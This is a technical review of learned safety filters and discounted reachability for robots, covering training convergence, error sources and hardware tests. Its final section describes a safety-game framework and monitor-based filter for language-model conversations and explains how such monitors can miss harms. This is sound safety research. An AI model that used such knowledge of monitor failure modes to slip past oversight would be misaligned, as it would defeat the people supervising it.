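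The poor one-step results may be due more to short training than to discounting. At γ = 0.99, a failure up to 68 steps away should be visible if the margins before and after it are equally large. But training lasted only 2,000 updates, and the target network lagged the trained one by about 200 updates because it moved 5% of the way towards it every tenth update. Information about a fall could therefore travel back only about ten steps, except where the network generalised from similar states.

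The experimenters also applied networks trained in simulation to recordings of a real G1 with 29 movable joints:

| Training target | Robot pushed | Balls thrown |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.99 | 20% | 31% |
| q = 0 (one step) | 32% | 54% |
| Stopping form | 45% | 72% |
| Full recordings, supervised | 20% | 23% |

These are again the shares of unsafe states labelled safe. Even the supervised network went from 0.09% in simulation to 20% on the pushed robot, so most of this increase probably comes from the difference between simulation and reality.

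The hardware comparison also favours the new method because its networks had additional training terms, including one for classifying the sign of the value, while the stopping form had only the squared error. In simulation, without these terms, the one-step variant and the stopping form were within two percentage points of each other, but on the real robot they differed by 13 and 18 points. The longer look-ahead is therefore only one source of the advantage over the stopping form on hardware.

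*λ-Reachability* suggests using its targets inside actor-critic methods, but this would be difficult in a game such as ISAACS. The replay buffer contains moves by earlier controllers and opponents, so the smallest margin along a recorded stretch depends on how well those players did. If the recorded disturbance was weaker than the current one, a 100-step target can be too high, making a state look safer than it is. The one-step target avoids this because the current actors choose the next moves. Using fresh games between the current networks would also avoid it, but most of the old data would have to be discarded after each change of policy.

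## Does training converge, and how close do learned controllers come to the true solution?

The discounted equation has exactly one solution, and repeating the exact update converges to it from any starting guess. The convergence proof assumes an exact maximum and minimum at every state. Neural training replaces these with small gradient steps on three networks at once, and each network's best step depends on the other two. Training may therefore never find the solution, because the networks can cycle or settle where no small change helps either player, although a large one would. A trained network's error is best measured on systems small enough to solve on a grid.

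### Cycling around a solution

Suppose each player has a single adjustable number, θ for the controller and ψ for the disturbance, and the payoff is

J = θ²/2 + 2θψ + ψ²/2.

For a given θ, the disturbance's best response is ψ = −2θ, which gives J = −1.5θ². The controller should therefore choose θ = 0, and the best response is then ψ = 0.

Gradient training moves θ to raise J and ψ to lower it. If both players take steps of 0.1 times the slope, θ and ψ spiral away from the solution, and their distance from it grows by about 1.5% per step. This happens because the term θ²/2 increases J as θ moves away from zero, and the disturbance adapts too late to stop the controller. If the disturbance learns four times as fast, they spiral inwards and the distance shrinks by about 9% per step. For very small steps, training converges in this example whenever the disturbance learns faster than the controller.

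### A critic that anticipates the players

*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect and also changes how the critic learns. It treats training as a game in which the critic commits first, the controller second and the disturbance last. The disturbance has a higher learning rate than the controller.

The critic's loss L is the squared gap between its estimates and their targets. The targets contain the actors' next moves, so a change in the critic's parameters ω affects L directly and also through the actors, who adapt to the new critic. ISAACS uses only the direct effect. MAGICS uses both:

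dL/dω = ∂L/∂ω + (dθ*/dω) ∂L/∂θ + (dψ*/dω) ∂L/∂ψ,

where θ and ψ are now the parameters of the two actor networks, and θ* and ψ* are the values they would settle at for a given critic. Computing the extra terms requires second derivatives. With soft actor-critic, the full calculation makes each step about 10.5 times as expensive as an ordinary one, and an approximation brings this down to 1.8 times.

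By the main theorem, all three networks converge with probability one to a strict local equilibrium if training starts close enough to it and the disturbance learns sufficiently faster than the controller. At such an equilibrium, the disturbance does worse if it changes slightly, and the controller does worse if it changes slightly and the disturbance then responds. The theorem also requires the learning rates to shrink over time, with the critic's shrinking faster than the actors'. Usually the critic learns faster than the actors so that they can rely on its estimates.

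Wang and colleagues also prove that when the ratio of learning rates is large enough, stationary points of the actors' game that are not equilibria are unstable, so a slight perturbation moves training away from them.

An engineer can't use the theorem to determine how close to the equilibrium training must start or which ratio is sufficient, because both depend on the equilibrium, which nobody knows in advance. The equilibrium may also be a poor one. A car controller that always passes an obstacle on the left can be locally optimal even if passing on the right is safer, because steering slightly more to the right only brings the car closer to the obstacle. Wang and colleagues note that an equilibrium between whole policies generally differs from the one the Isaacs equation describes, which is optimal at every state.

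The proof also assumes smooth losses and gradient errors that average to zero. But the safety target contains a minimum, which isn't smooth everywhere, and the approximation of the second derivatives that needs less computation may introduce a systematic error. The theorem therefore supports the design of the algorithm but doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will converge.

### Tournaments between trained players

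To test the algorithm, Wang and colleagues let controllers and disturbances from different training methods play each other. In a pendulum game, the controller won if it swung the pendulum up in time and kept it within 10 degrees of the vertical. One comparison method kept the faster disturbance but dropped the critic's extra terms, and another used equal learning rates throughout. With soft actor-critic, the controllers won these shares of their games:

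| Controller | Against MAGICS disturbance | Against faster disturbance, ordinary critic | Against equal-rates disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 66.5% | 63.25% | 80.75% |
| Faster disturbance, ordinary critic | 51.5% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Equal rates | 61.25% | 60.25% | 80.25% |

The faster learning rate produced stronger attackers. The equal-rates controller won 80% of its games against its own training partner but only 61% against the MAGICS disturbance, so a test against the training partner would have overstated its robustness. The MAGICS controller was only slightly better than the equal-rates one, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points.

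With a different learning algorithm, advantage actor-critic, the MAGICS controller won 67% to 79% of its games, compared with 53% to 60% for the controller trained with equal rates. Speeding up the disturbance without changing the critic gave the worst controller, which won 36% to 41%. Here, the faster disturbance and the changed critic seem to help only when used together.

The same tournament gives a reason to doubt that training reached a global equilibrium. At equilibrium, no other disturbance should do better against the MAGICS controller than its own partner. But the controller won 78.8% of its games against its partner and only 67.4% against the disturbance trained with the ordinary critic. This evidence is indirect because training optimised a reward rather than the share of games won.

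In a simulated running task, the MAGICS controller trained with advantage actor-critic earned about 2.7 times the reward of the equal-rates controller when both faced the MAGICS disturbance. The ratio was about 1.5 with soft actor-critic. Neither the pendulum nor the running task used the smallest safety margin as its payoff.

Training converges for the safety version of MAGICS, which uses the stopping form as the critic's target. Wang and colleagues trained MAGICS and ISAACS for 1.5 million steps each on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state dimensions, using tugs of up to 50 newtons. They then ran both policies inside a safety filter on the real robot while a person pulled on it. The MAGICS robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds under pulls that peaked above 120 newtons, while the ISAACS robot fell under a pull that peaked below 120 newtons. The result is encouraging, but the person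 didn't apply identical forces in the two runs, and forces far above the training bound lie outside the game that either method tried to solve.

Oh and colleagues also give the disturbance a faster learning rate. To address the problem of controllers training against a weak disturbance, they train another disturbance network after the main training, using controllers saved from several runs with different random seeds. This network also receives the control before it responds, so it can counter controls that the final controller would not choose.

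### A car with a known answer

The five-dimensional race car of Hsu and colleagues allows a direct comparison with the true solution. The car drives on a road 1.2 metres wide with five obstacles, and the disturbance can alter the rate of change of all five state variables. Hsu and colleagues evaluated the critic and simulated the learned policies from each of the grid's 91 million cells:

| Comparison with the grid solution | Error |
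|---|---|
| Critic, false-safe rate | 1.4% |
| Critic, false-unsafe rate | 20.4% |
| Truly safe states from which the learned controller fails against the grid's disturbance | 10.4% |
| Worst-case failures of the controller that the learned disturbance misses | 12% |

The paper gives these rates when describing plots of a single slice of the state space, with speed fixed at 1 metre per second and heading at zero, so they may not apply to the whole space. It also doesn't specify whether the critic's two rates are shares of all states, or whether one is a share of the truly unsafe states and the other a share of the truly safe states.

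The learned controller keeps the car safe from about 90% of the states where this is possible, and most of the states where it fails are near the edge of the safe set. Testing against the learned disturbance reveals 88% of the states from which the controller can be beaten. An engineer without a grid solution would have only this test, and would wrongly count the other 12% as safe.

The comparison of ISAACS with domain randomisation used 400 simulated runs per setting and three random seeds. Both methods started from a controller trained without disturbances. The randomised controller quickly became less safe as the disturbance bound grew. ISAACS, however, became more robust when its training allowed larger disturbances, and with the largest bound it came close to the optimal controller computed on a grid. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact figures.

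As in the corridor, random pushes largely cancel. Over ten steps, pushes drawn uniformly between −d and d typically produce a drift of about 1.8d, while an adversary that always pushes in the same direction produces 10d. With five disturbance inputs, random sampling also almost never puts all five near their worst values at once.

Oh and colleagues made a second comparison with a grid, on a pendulum that fails if it tilts more than 60 degrees. Their learned safe set nearly filled the true one and was much larger than the sets given by two hand-designed formulas. They show this in a plot, but the gap between the formulas and the true set can also be calculated. At the upright position, the strongest control can keep a pendulum from failing when it is rotating at up to about 3.0 radians per second, while the less restrictive formula allows only about 0.98.

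### Where the car's errors come from

Most of the critic's errors in the car test were false-unsafe. Discounting alone cannot explain this. The exact solution of the stopping form is never below the true value, so all its errors would be false-safe.

A weak controller explains some of the safe states with negative values, because the critic's values reflect the current controller's moves rather than the best ones. But the learned controller fails from only 10.4% of the truly safe states. If the 20.4% is also a share of the truly safe states, then at least 10% of those states have a negative value even though the controller would survive from them against the worst disturbance.

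These remaining errors must come from the critic or its training data. The actors choose partly random moves during training, some of which are bad. Low values on the unsafe side can also spread to nearby safe states, and the discount corrects them only slowly. The results don't separate these causes.

The low false-safe rate also doesn't prove that γ was close enough to one, because the network's pessimistic error can offset the optimistic error from discounting. Suppose the true value at some state is −0.05. If discounting adds 0.08, the state would wrongly be labeled safe, but if the network's own error also subtracts 0.04, the result is −0.01 and the state is correctly labeled unsafe.

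Discounting may well have had little effect on this road. The car is 0.2 metres wide, so its margin can never exceed 0.5 metres, and a car that has lost control quickly reaches the edge or an obstacle. But a slight collision is hard to detect from the discounted value, even when the car is close to it. If the margin is 0.2 metres until the car crosses the boundary by 2 centimetres, the stopping form at γ = 0.99 becomes positive only ten steps, or one second, before the failure.

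A cleaner test would be to solve both the discounted and the undiscounted equation on the grid. The difference between the two solutions is the error due to discounting, and the difference between the network and the discounted solution is the error due to learning. The race car problem is small enough for this test, but Hsu and colleagues compare the network only with the undiscounted solution.

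The pattern of errors can also change from one system to another. In the drone test by Feng and colleagues, ISAACS labeled as safe most of the starting states from which its own policy failed, so the low false-safe rate on the car gives little assurance about a larger system.

### Learning a value whose sign does not depend on γ

The 2022 experiments on reach-avoid games by Li and colleagues come closer to separating the two errors. Li and colleagues solve the same discounted equation with a table and with a neural network, using the scaled margin, for which every γ below one gives the same winning set in theory.

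Their first system was a point with controlled acceleration, which has two state dimensions. The controller could accelerate it by 1 in either direction and the disturbance by 0.5. The network's winning sets resembled the table's for each γ they tried. The table's sets should have been identical for every γ, but they differed somewhat. Li and colleagues suggest this is because powers of a small γ become too small to distinguish from zero. Since the table has no network error, the discrepancy comes from the discount combined with the numerical method.

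To make the network cautious, they add a penalty κ on high values to its loss. In the exact version, every update subtracts κ from the value, and earlier subtractions carry over to later updates with a factor of at most γ. The resulting value V_κ therefore satisfies

V_γ − κ/(1 − γ) ≤ V_κ ≤ V_γ − κ.

They tried this on a six-dimensional system with three carts. One cart had to reach a target zone while staying at least 2 units away from the other two. They used γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.02 seconds, and simulated 1,000 starting states from each learned winning set for up to 1,000 steps:

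| Penalty κ | Successful runs | Size of learned set, relative to κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 88.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 82.5% |

For every 100 states in the set without a penalty, the strongest penalty reduces the number of failing states from about 15 to 7 and the number of successful states from about 85 to 75. Each row comes from one trained network, and the training times differed, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

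Combined with the discount, the penalty can remove winnable states from the set. The target margin in this game is at most 2, so a success N steps away is worth at most 2 × 0.99^N. With κ = 0.05, the exact penalised value is therefore negative at any state more than 367 steps, or 7.3 seconds, from success, even if the controller can win from there.

The results were worse for the pure safety version of the game. Li and colleagues needed a larger network, and only 79.2% of the states they sampled from the learned safe set stayed safe for 600 steps. With the scaled margin, the exact value is zero throughout the safe set, so the network has to detect very small differences.

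All these success rates were measured against the learned disturbance, which may miss attacks, as it did in the car test. Li and colleagues noticed states where the two learned policies were inconsistent with each other, and suggest that training may have stopped at a local optimum. They had no grid solution in six dimensions. But the two other carts follow fixed paths once their starting positions and speeds are known, so for any one such start, a grid over the controlled cart's position, speed and time would have given the true winning set.

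### Changing the discount on a grid

*Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* varies the discount rate without any neural network, also with a value whose sign is correct at every rate. Its test system is a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer, on a grid of about 156,000 points. A stronger discount makes the computation much faster:

| Discount rate λ | Computing time |
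|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75.8 s |
| 10 | 18.0 s |
| 100 | 4.5 s |
| 10,000 | 1.9 s |

When the car also had to stay in the target region after reaching it, rates between 1.5 and 3 gave nearly the same set. At rates of 5 and above, the computed value oscillated near the obstacles and the boundary of the set was wrong.

A one-dimensional example shows why. A point that moves at a speed of up to 1 has to get within 1 unit of the centre while staying within 2 units of it. It can do this from anywhere in the allowed range, and from the edge it needs one second, or 50 time steps. At λ = 100, the program stopped after six steps because the values had almost stopped changing, but information about the target had not yet reached the edge. Even with a much stricter stopping rule, small positive errors from neighbours outside the range gave states near the edge the wrong label. The paper recommends a discount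 rate between one and three times the growth rate of the dynamics.

A weak discount has a cost of its own, because the undiscounted value can jump. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, give the example

x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d),

where the control can be up to 1 in size and the disturbance up to 0.5. The controller has to bring x below −1 without letting it fall to −2, and it can do so from any start between −2 and 0.5. The undiscounted value is about 0.5 just below x = 0.5 and −1.5 at that point. A continuous network can't reproduce this jump.

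With the scaled margin at γ = 0.99, the value instead falls smoothly to zero at x = 0.5. Near that point, the value is about a quarter of the distance to the boundary, so a network error of 0.01 shifts the boundary by about 0.04, which is small for a set 2.5 units wide. The paper reports that the smoother value seems to speed up learning. Its method also avoids solving a series of problems with γ closer and closer to one.

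Discounting sometimes makes little visible difference. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) trains a related safety function with and without a discount and finds safe sets of similar shape, though it doesn't quantify the remaining differences. Its temporal-difference method includes an extra loss term that favours the solution with the largest safe set. This term counteracts the overly pessimistic solutions of the undiscounted equation, which may be why the method works without a discount.

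### Which error to measure

The average error of a learned value can be a poor measure of safety. In the thrown-ball task of *λ-Reachability*, the network trained with the long look-ahead had a mean squared error of 0.13 and labelled 6% of unsafe states safe. The network trained with the stopping form had an error of 0.18 but labelled 60% of them safe. The network trained on full recordings mislabelled only 2%, although its error of 0.14 was slightly worse than the long look-ahead's. A small error can change a state's label when the value is close to zero, while a large error deep inside the safe set leaves the label the same.

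This task had no adversary, so cycling between two players cannot explain the errors. Even if the players converged, the critic could still be inaccurate.

Training never removes the residual of the continuous-time equation everywhere, so *ConDR* (2026) trains the network towards a function that satisfies the equation as an inequality. Such a function may count some safe states as dangerous, but it counts every truly dangerous state as dangerous. This holds only if the inequality is satisfied at every state, including those that training never sampled.

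## What can a learned discounted value certify?

A positive learned value certifies nothing on its own. Several errors can separate a critic's output from the behaviour of a real machine, and any of them can change its sign. Engineers therefore use the learned networks as components of a filter and look for a guarantee in the filter's other parts.

### Where a positive value can go wrong

Take the robot 80 centimetres from the wall again, moving at 2 metres per second, with a controller that brakes as hard as it can. Each row of the table adds one more error to the calculation:

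| Calculation | Smallest margin |
|---|---|
| Real gust of 1.5 m/s², above the assumed limit | −0.53 m |
| Strongest allowed gust, 1 m/s² | −0.20 m |
| Learned adversary that pushes with only 0.5 m/s² | 0.00 m |
| The same run in the stopping form, γ = 0.99, steps of 0.1 s | +0.025 m |
| Critic's output, if the network adds an error of 0.05 | +0.075 m |

The robot can hit the wall even though the last number is positive. A weak learned adversary can only raise the value, as can discounting in the stopping form, while network error can raise or lower it. A real disturbance inside the assumed bounds does no more damage than the worst allowed one, but the calculation does not apply to disturbances outside those bounds or to modelling errors that the modelled disturbance does not cover.

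Letting γ approach one removes only the discount error, which is 2.5 centimetres here. The other three errors remain, and the network error may grow because training gets harder as γ rises.

A weak controller is less dangerous. If the value correctly describes a controller that brakes too gently, the filter intervenes earlier than necessary, but it doesn't let the robot into a state from which that controller will fail.

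The simplest filter switches to the safety controller when the critic's value drops below a threshold ε, and all four errors can affect it. Raising ε helps only if ε exceeds the combined size of the errors, which nobody knows in advance. For the robot above, ε would have to exceed 0.075.

### Playing the game out before acting

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that simulates the next few seconds instead of relying on the critic. The simulation starts from the machine's current state and applies the task controller's proposed action. The learned safety controller then acts for the remaining steps, while the learned adversary attacks throughout. If the machine wins this simulated game, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over the real machine.

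The decision uses margins measured directly in the simulation, so the critic's error and the discount affect it only indirectly, by having shaped the two players during training. The remaining sources of error are the learned adversary's weakness and anything outside the assumed bounds.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a failure in simulation is stronger evidence than a win. If the simulated machine fails, the alarm is justified, because an allowed disturbance defeats the safety controller after the proposed action. A better safety controller might still have survived. A win is less conclusive because a stronger adversary might have beaten the machine.

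The definition of winning must also account for what happens after the simulation ends. Nguyen and colleagues require the machine to reach a set where a simple controller is known to keep it safe forever. For a walking robot, this is a low stance on all four feet. A filter that only requires the machine to avoid failure for H steps would miss a crash at step H + 1. In their simulations, the filter that required reaching the safe set prevented every fall even with a horizon of only 10 steps, although it intervened more often at short horizons. When the filter only required avoiding failure over a short horizon, the robot fell more often than it did without a filter. Like a strong discount, a short horizon is thus optimistic when the task is only to avoid failure and cautious when the machine must also reach a target.

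### Covering every allowed disturbance

The robust-rollout filter in ISAACS also removes the dependence on the learned adversary. At each step, Hsu and colleagues do the following:

1. They simulate the proposed action and then H steps of the learned controller, with no disturbance. This gives a planned path.
2. They approximate the dynamics near this path by linear equations and compute a tracking controller, which steers the machine back towards the path when something pushes it off.
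3. They compute a set R_τ that contains every deviation the allowed disturbances could cause by step τ.
4. They check that the path, widened by these sets, never touches the failure set, and that tracking never demands more than the motors can deliver.

If the check succeeds, the proposed action goes ahead. If it fails, the machine follows the tracking plan from the last successful check.

The deviation sets obey

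R_(τ+1) = A_τ R_τ ⊕ B_τ D ⊕ E_τ,

where D is the set of allowed disturbances, E_τ bounds the error of the linear approximation, and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. The matrix A_τ describes how a deviation evolves under tracking, and B_τ how a disturbance enters.

In the corridor where the controller can push by 0.2 and the disturbance by 0.1, the possible deviation from the planned path grows by 0.1 per step without tracking and soon fills the corridor. If the tracking controller cancels half of any deviation at each step, the deviation is at most 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and never exceeds 0.2. The planned path must therefore stay 0.2 away from the walls. Tracking can also use up to half of the controller's push, leaving only 0.1 for the plan. As a result, the filter rejects some safe actions that the exact solution would allow.

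Hsu and colleagues prove that if the check succeeds at the starting state with the learned controller's own action, the filter keeps the system out of the failure set for at least H + 1 steps under every allowed disturbance. This holds because, even if every later check fails, the system stays inside the widened path, which the filter has already found to be clear. Each new success restarts the count. The learned controller supplies only a candidate path, so the theorem holds however badly training went, though a bad controller will pass fewer checks.

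With 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, the guarantee lasts 5.1 seconds. To extend it to infinite time, the check must also confirm that the whole widened path enters a set in which a known controller can keep the machine despite every allowed disturbance. The robot in the wind has such a set because it can stop and its motors can overpower the gusts.

The theorem requires a reliable bound E_τ on the linearisation error. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues instead enlarged the disturbance bounds by 5%, without proving that this is enough. The test therefore supports the method but does not fully meet the theorem's conditions.

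### Three filters on one race car

The five-dimensional race car allows a fair comparison, because the grid solution supplies a truly worst-case disturbance. Hsu and colleagues chose 395 starting states from which the task controller would fail but the learned safety controller could survive that disturbance. Any failure was therefore the filter's fault for switching too late. The rates are averages over three training runs:

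| Filter | Safe runs | How often it intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, threshold 0 | 94% | not described |
| Critic, threshold 0.05 | 100% | about as often as the robust rollout |
| Learned controller against learned adversary | 99% | nearly as rarely as the grid solution |
| Robust rollout, 50 steps | 100% | more often |

The paper plots the intervention rates but doesn't give their numerical values. Nguyen and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that the robust filter made five times as many overrides as a filter based on the grid solution.

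Out of 395 runs, 94% means about 24 failures and 99% about four. The critic failed more often than its low rate of labelling unsafe states safe might suggest, because a task controller that keeps pushing for speed drives the car to the edge of the estimated safe set, where the critic makes most of its mistakes.

A threshold of 0.05 eliminated the failures but caused more interventions. The margin on this road never exceeds half a metre, so 0.05 is a tenth of the full range. Hsu and colleagues note that an engineer would have to tune the threshold by hand, which is difficult before the machine is in use. Even a test with no failures is weaker evidence than a theorem. If the 395 starts were a random sample, that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.8%.

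### Gameplay on four legs

Nguyen and colleagues applied the gameplay filter to two four-legged robots with 36 state dimensions, for which no grid solution exists. They avoided the robust rollout because its reachable sets make a filter too restrictive. During training, the adversary could apply a force of up to 50 newtons anywhere on the body, and the ground was always flat. Each simulated game lasted 300 steps, or three seconds, and ran on a single processor core.

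In the physical tests, people pulled on one of the robots, a Ghost Robotics S40, with a rope, or sent it across a slope and soft mounds that the training had not included:

| | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled: runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pulled: single pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Pulled: share of steps with an intervention | 17% | 10% | – |
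| Uneven ground: runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Uneven ground: share of steps with an intervention | 19% | 22% | – |
| Uneven ground: average time to the goal | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

In each run that the gameplay filter lost, the peak force was at least 52.7 newtons, just outside the range the filter had trained for. The critic filter lost a run with a peak force of only 40 newtons. A person can't pull a rope exactly the same way twice, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as a precise comparison.

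On the second robot, a Unitree Go2, the gameplay filter survived 8 of 10 runs and one pull of 215 newtons. The manufacturer's walking controller survived 7 of 10 runs, so the filter was only a small improvement over a good commercial controller in this test.

The experimenters also compared safety controllers without a filter. The one trained against the adversary withstood pulls of 100 to 150 newtons, depending on direction, and one trained with random disturbances withstood 43 to 72. Controllers trained with ordinary rewards flipped the robot over before anyone pulled on it, and so did a version of ISAACS trained only to avoid failure. Controllers trained on the reach-avoid payoff were more robust because they brought the robot to a stable stance.

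The hardest test was in simulation. Nguyen and colleagues froze each control scheme and trained a new adversary specifically to defeat it, then played 1,000 games for every pairing. These are the shares of games without a fall:

| Disturbance | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | Safety controller alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the gameplay filter | 3% | 10% | 17% |
| Trained against the critic filter | 45% | 44% | 44% |
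| Trained against the safety controller | 42% | 37% | 37% |
| Random | 84% | 86% | 88% |

Every scheme looks robust against random pushes. A dedicated adversary beat the gameplay filter in 97% of games, which is hard to reconcile with the good results on hardware unless the people with the rope were much weaker opponents. Some starting states may have been unrecoverable for any controller. But the safety controller alone survived 17% of games against the same adversary from the same 1,000 starts, so from at least 14% of the starts the robot fell with the filter and stayed up with the safety controller alone. In those games, the filter's simulated adversary was too weak to reveal the danger.

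Nguyen and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the lack of convergence theory, writing that the method should not be "placed in sole charge of a truly safety-critical system".

### Other routes to a guarantee

A single simulated trajectory can show that a whole neighbourhood of starting states is safe if the dynamics limit how fast trajectories separate. In the system x' = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d), with disturbances of up to 0.5 and controls fixed in advance, a starting uncertainty of 0.05 grows to about 0.4 after 50 steps. If the simulated trajectory stays farther than this from the failure set, every trajectory from the neighbourhood is safe for those 50 steps. After 200 steps the uncertainty is 3.5, which is wider than the region of interest, so long horizons need feedback or a finer division of the starting states.

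Li and colleagues pair their Lipschitz continuous value function with certificates that every state in a set can safely reach the target under every allowed disturbance. A machine can compute these certificates for its surroundings while it runs. A bound on the slope of the exact value would not be enough to certify a set, because the network's estimate may be wrong even at the state an engineer tests.

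Conformal prediction gives a weaker, statistical guarantee that needs no model. *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), which trains one filter for several two-armed robots, cites work that uses this method to bound the errors of learned filters. In its simplest form, an engineer collects 99 random starting states from which the safety controller fails and sets the threshold at the highest value the critic gives any of them. The value of another failing state drawn in the same way then exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1%. The guarantee covers errors from both the network and the discount, because it depends only on the critic's final output. It no longer holds if an opponent picks the starting state or changes tactics after the calibration. *CrossSafe* trains its own critic on the discounted safety equation without an adversary. Its filter reduced collisions on a robot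 it had not been trained on, but it has no such bound.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, address a different weakness, the abrupt switching between two controllers. Their filter adjusts the proposed input u_raw at every step by solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program:

minimise |u − u_raw|² subject to (rate of change of V_λ under u) ≥ −αV_λ.

The value V_λ, with discount rate λ, is allowed to fall quickly while it is high but not at all once it reaches zero. The choice of α sets how quickly it may fall. Two networks learn the value and its rate of change from recorded steps, without a formula for the dynamics.

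The discount can make this problem unsolvable. Where the value is below the current margin g, the continuous-time stopping form fixes the best achievable rate of change at −λ(g − V_λ). The constraint can therefore be satisfied only if

V_λ ≥ λg/(α + λ).

Near the edge of the discounted safe set, no input meets the constraint. Kim and Kim lower λ during training from 0.1/Δt to 0.0001/Δt. With steps of 0.01 seconds and α = 0.5, this lowers the required minimum from 95% of the current margin to 2%. After training, an input met the constraint in every one of a million filter calls on three simple systems, but none did in 0.23% of calls on a simulated hopping robot. When no input meets the constraint, the filter applies the one that raises the estimated value fastest. This formulation does not include disturbances, so even an exact solution would not certify safety in gusts.

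### What a filter costs

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter that overrides a learning robot need not keep it from learning its task well. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which leaves an action alone if it keeps the robot in the largest possible safe set and otherwise replaces it with one that does. They treat the filter as part of the environment and train the task controller with ordinary reinforcement learning.

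The best performance achievable with the filter equals that of the best safe policy. It is at least as good because every safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, and it cannot be better because whatever the filter lets through is safe. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems therefore converges to this performance here. The theorem assumes that training starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

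Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled robot with more than 40 observation dimensions. It had to drive to a goal between pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. With a filter that simulated the learned safety controller until the robot had stopped, the robot committed no violations in either task over five training runs. With a filter that relied on the critic's value, it committed some, but fewer than with two unfiltered methods. Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. In the circling task, the first filter also sped up learning, probably because the robot spent less time running into walls.

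No learned filter is perfect, however. The theorem also compares performance only with that of the best *safe* policy. If the designer requires safety against very strong disturbances, that policy may itself be slow, and the comparison does not include this loss of speed.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

The main objection to worst-case play is that real disturbances are not chosen to make a machine fail. In the corridor where the disturbance pushes harder, no state is safe against worst-case pushes, yet under random pushes the cart would typically run for millions of steps before failing. On uneven ground, the four-legged robot took two and a half times as long with the gameplay filter as without one.

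Nguyen and colleagues reply that "worst case" means the worst case within a set that the designer chooses, so a robot is too cautious only if the set includes events that do not matter, which the designer should remove. They compare this with lifts and bridges, which engineers certify for every load up to a limit rather than for 95% of loads. A gameplay filter can record the simulated fall that triggered each intervention, so its owner can judge whether the fall was worth avoiding. On uneven ground, the unfiltered robot fell in half of its runs.

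The reply is convincing for single events, such as one push of 50 newtons, but less convincing for sequences, because a bound on each push still allows a push in the most harmful direction at every step. To exclude such sequences while allowing each push on its own, the designer would have to limit something like the total push over a period, and the state would then need an extra dimension to track that total.

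In a contest, the opponent may actually be working against the player. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) studies a two-robot game in which each robot observes 62 numbers and chooses 12 inputs. It uses MAGICS to train a safety filter for each player against a worst-case opponent, before any training on the task itself. During play, the filter simulates the opponent's worst action before letting the player's own action through.

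A second objection is that the disturbance set is arbitrary. The guarantee depends on the disturbance limit, but the game gives no reason to set it at 50 newtons rather than 40 or 80. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* replaces the hand-set limit with a learned one. Its adversary perturbs the predictions of a learned simulator, within a plausible range set by a separate model of the simulator's uncertainty. Training cuts off an imagined trajectory when it leaves the region that the data support. This ties the disturbance to evidence, but the designer must still use judgement in setting the uncertainty model and the cut-off. If the uncertainty model is overconfident, the adversary is too weak, and training the filter does not correct this because the uncertainty model stays fixed.

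### The same game with a person in it

*Human-AI Safety*, by Bajcsy and Fisac, formulates the safety game between an AI system and its user. The state z is the system's internal representation of the interaction, for example a language model's encoding of the conversation so far. The system's action a is its next sentence or an online operation. The person's action h is anything they do in response, such as typing a reply or making a purchase. The failure set contains states in which the person has come to serious harm, such as injury or financial ruin. It does not include violations of ordinary preferences, because those preferences are part of the task.

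In the notation used so far, the equation is

V(z) = max_a min_h min{ g(z), E_o[V(f(z, a, h, o))] },

where the worst-case person picks h from the actions that the designers consider possible in state z, and o is what the system observes next. A filter built on the solution lets the system's normal output through as long as a cautious fallback policy could still prevent harm afterwards.

*Human-AI Safety* states a theorem for such filters. If the filter's monitor classifies the starting state as safe, the system never enters the failure set, whatever the normal policy proposes and whatever allowed action the person takes. The theorem holds for any fallback policy, but it depends on the monitor correctly predicting whether that policy will succeed. The equation also averages over observations, which weakens the sign test because, as with randomised policies, the average can be positive even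 when some runs end in harm. A guarantee for every run would need a minimum over observations as well.

For a robot, physics supplies most of the ingredients. For a conversation, designers would have to build them:

- a model f of how the interaction develops, including how people react to what the system writes
- a set of possible human actions for each state, including those of unusual people
- a failure set, drawn from explicit rules, common sense, direct feedback and what the system infers about a particular person
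- a margin g that measures how close a conversation is to harm

There is little evidence that current methods can supply these. For the failure set, Bajcsy and Fisac show a few exchanges in which GPT-4, a 2023 language model, judged whether microwaving a bowl was dangerous. They also define failure from the system's point of view, since a chatbot may not notice that it has hurt someone. A system that fails to recognise harm can therefore satisfy the theorem while causing it. This error adds to those in the robot's table, and neither a better adversary nor a larger γ reduces it.

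Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which would leave rare, severe failures possible. Their reason is that nobody can clearly define what such a system does not know.

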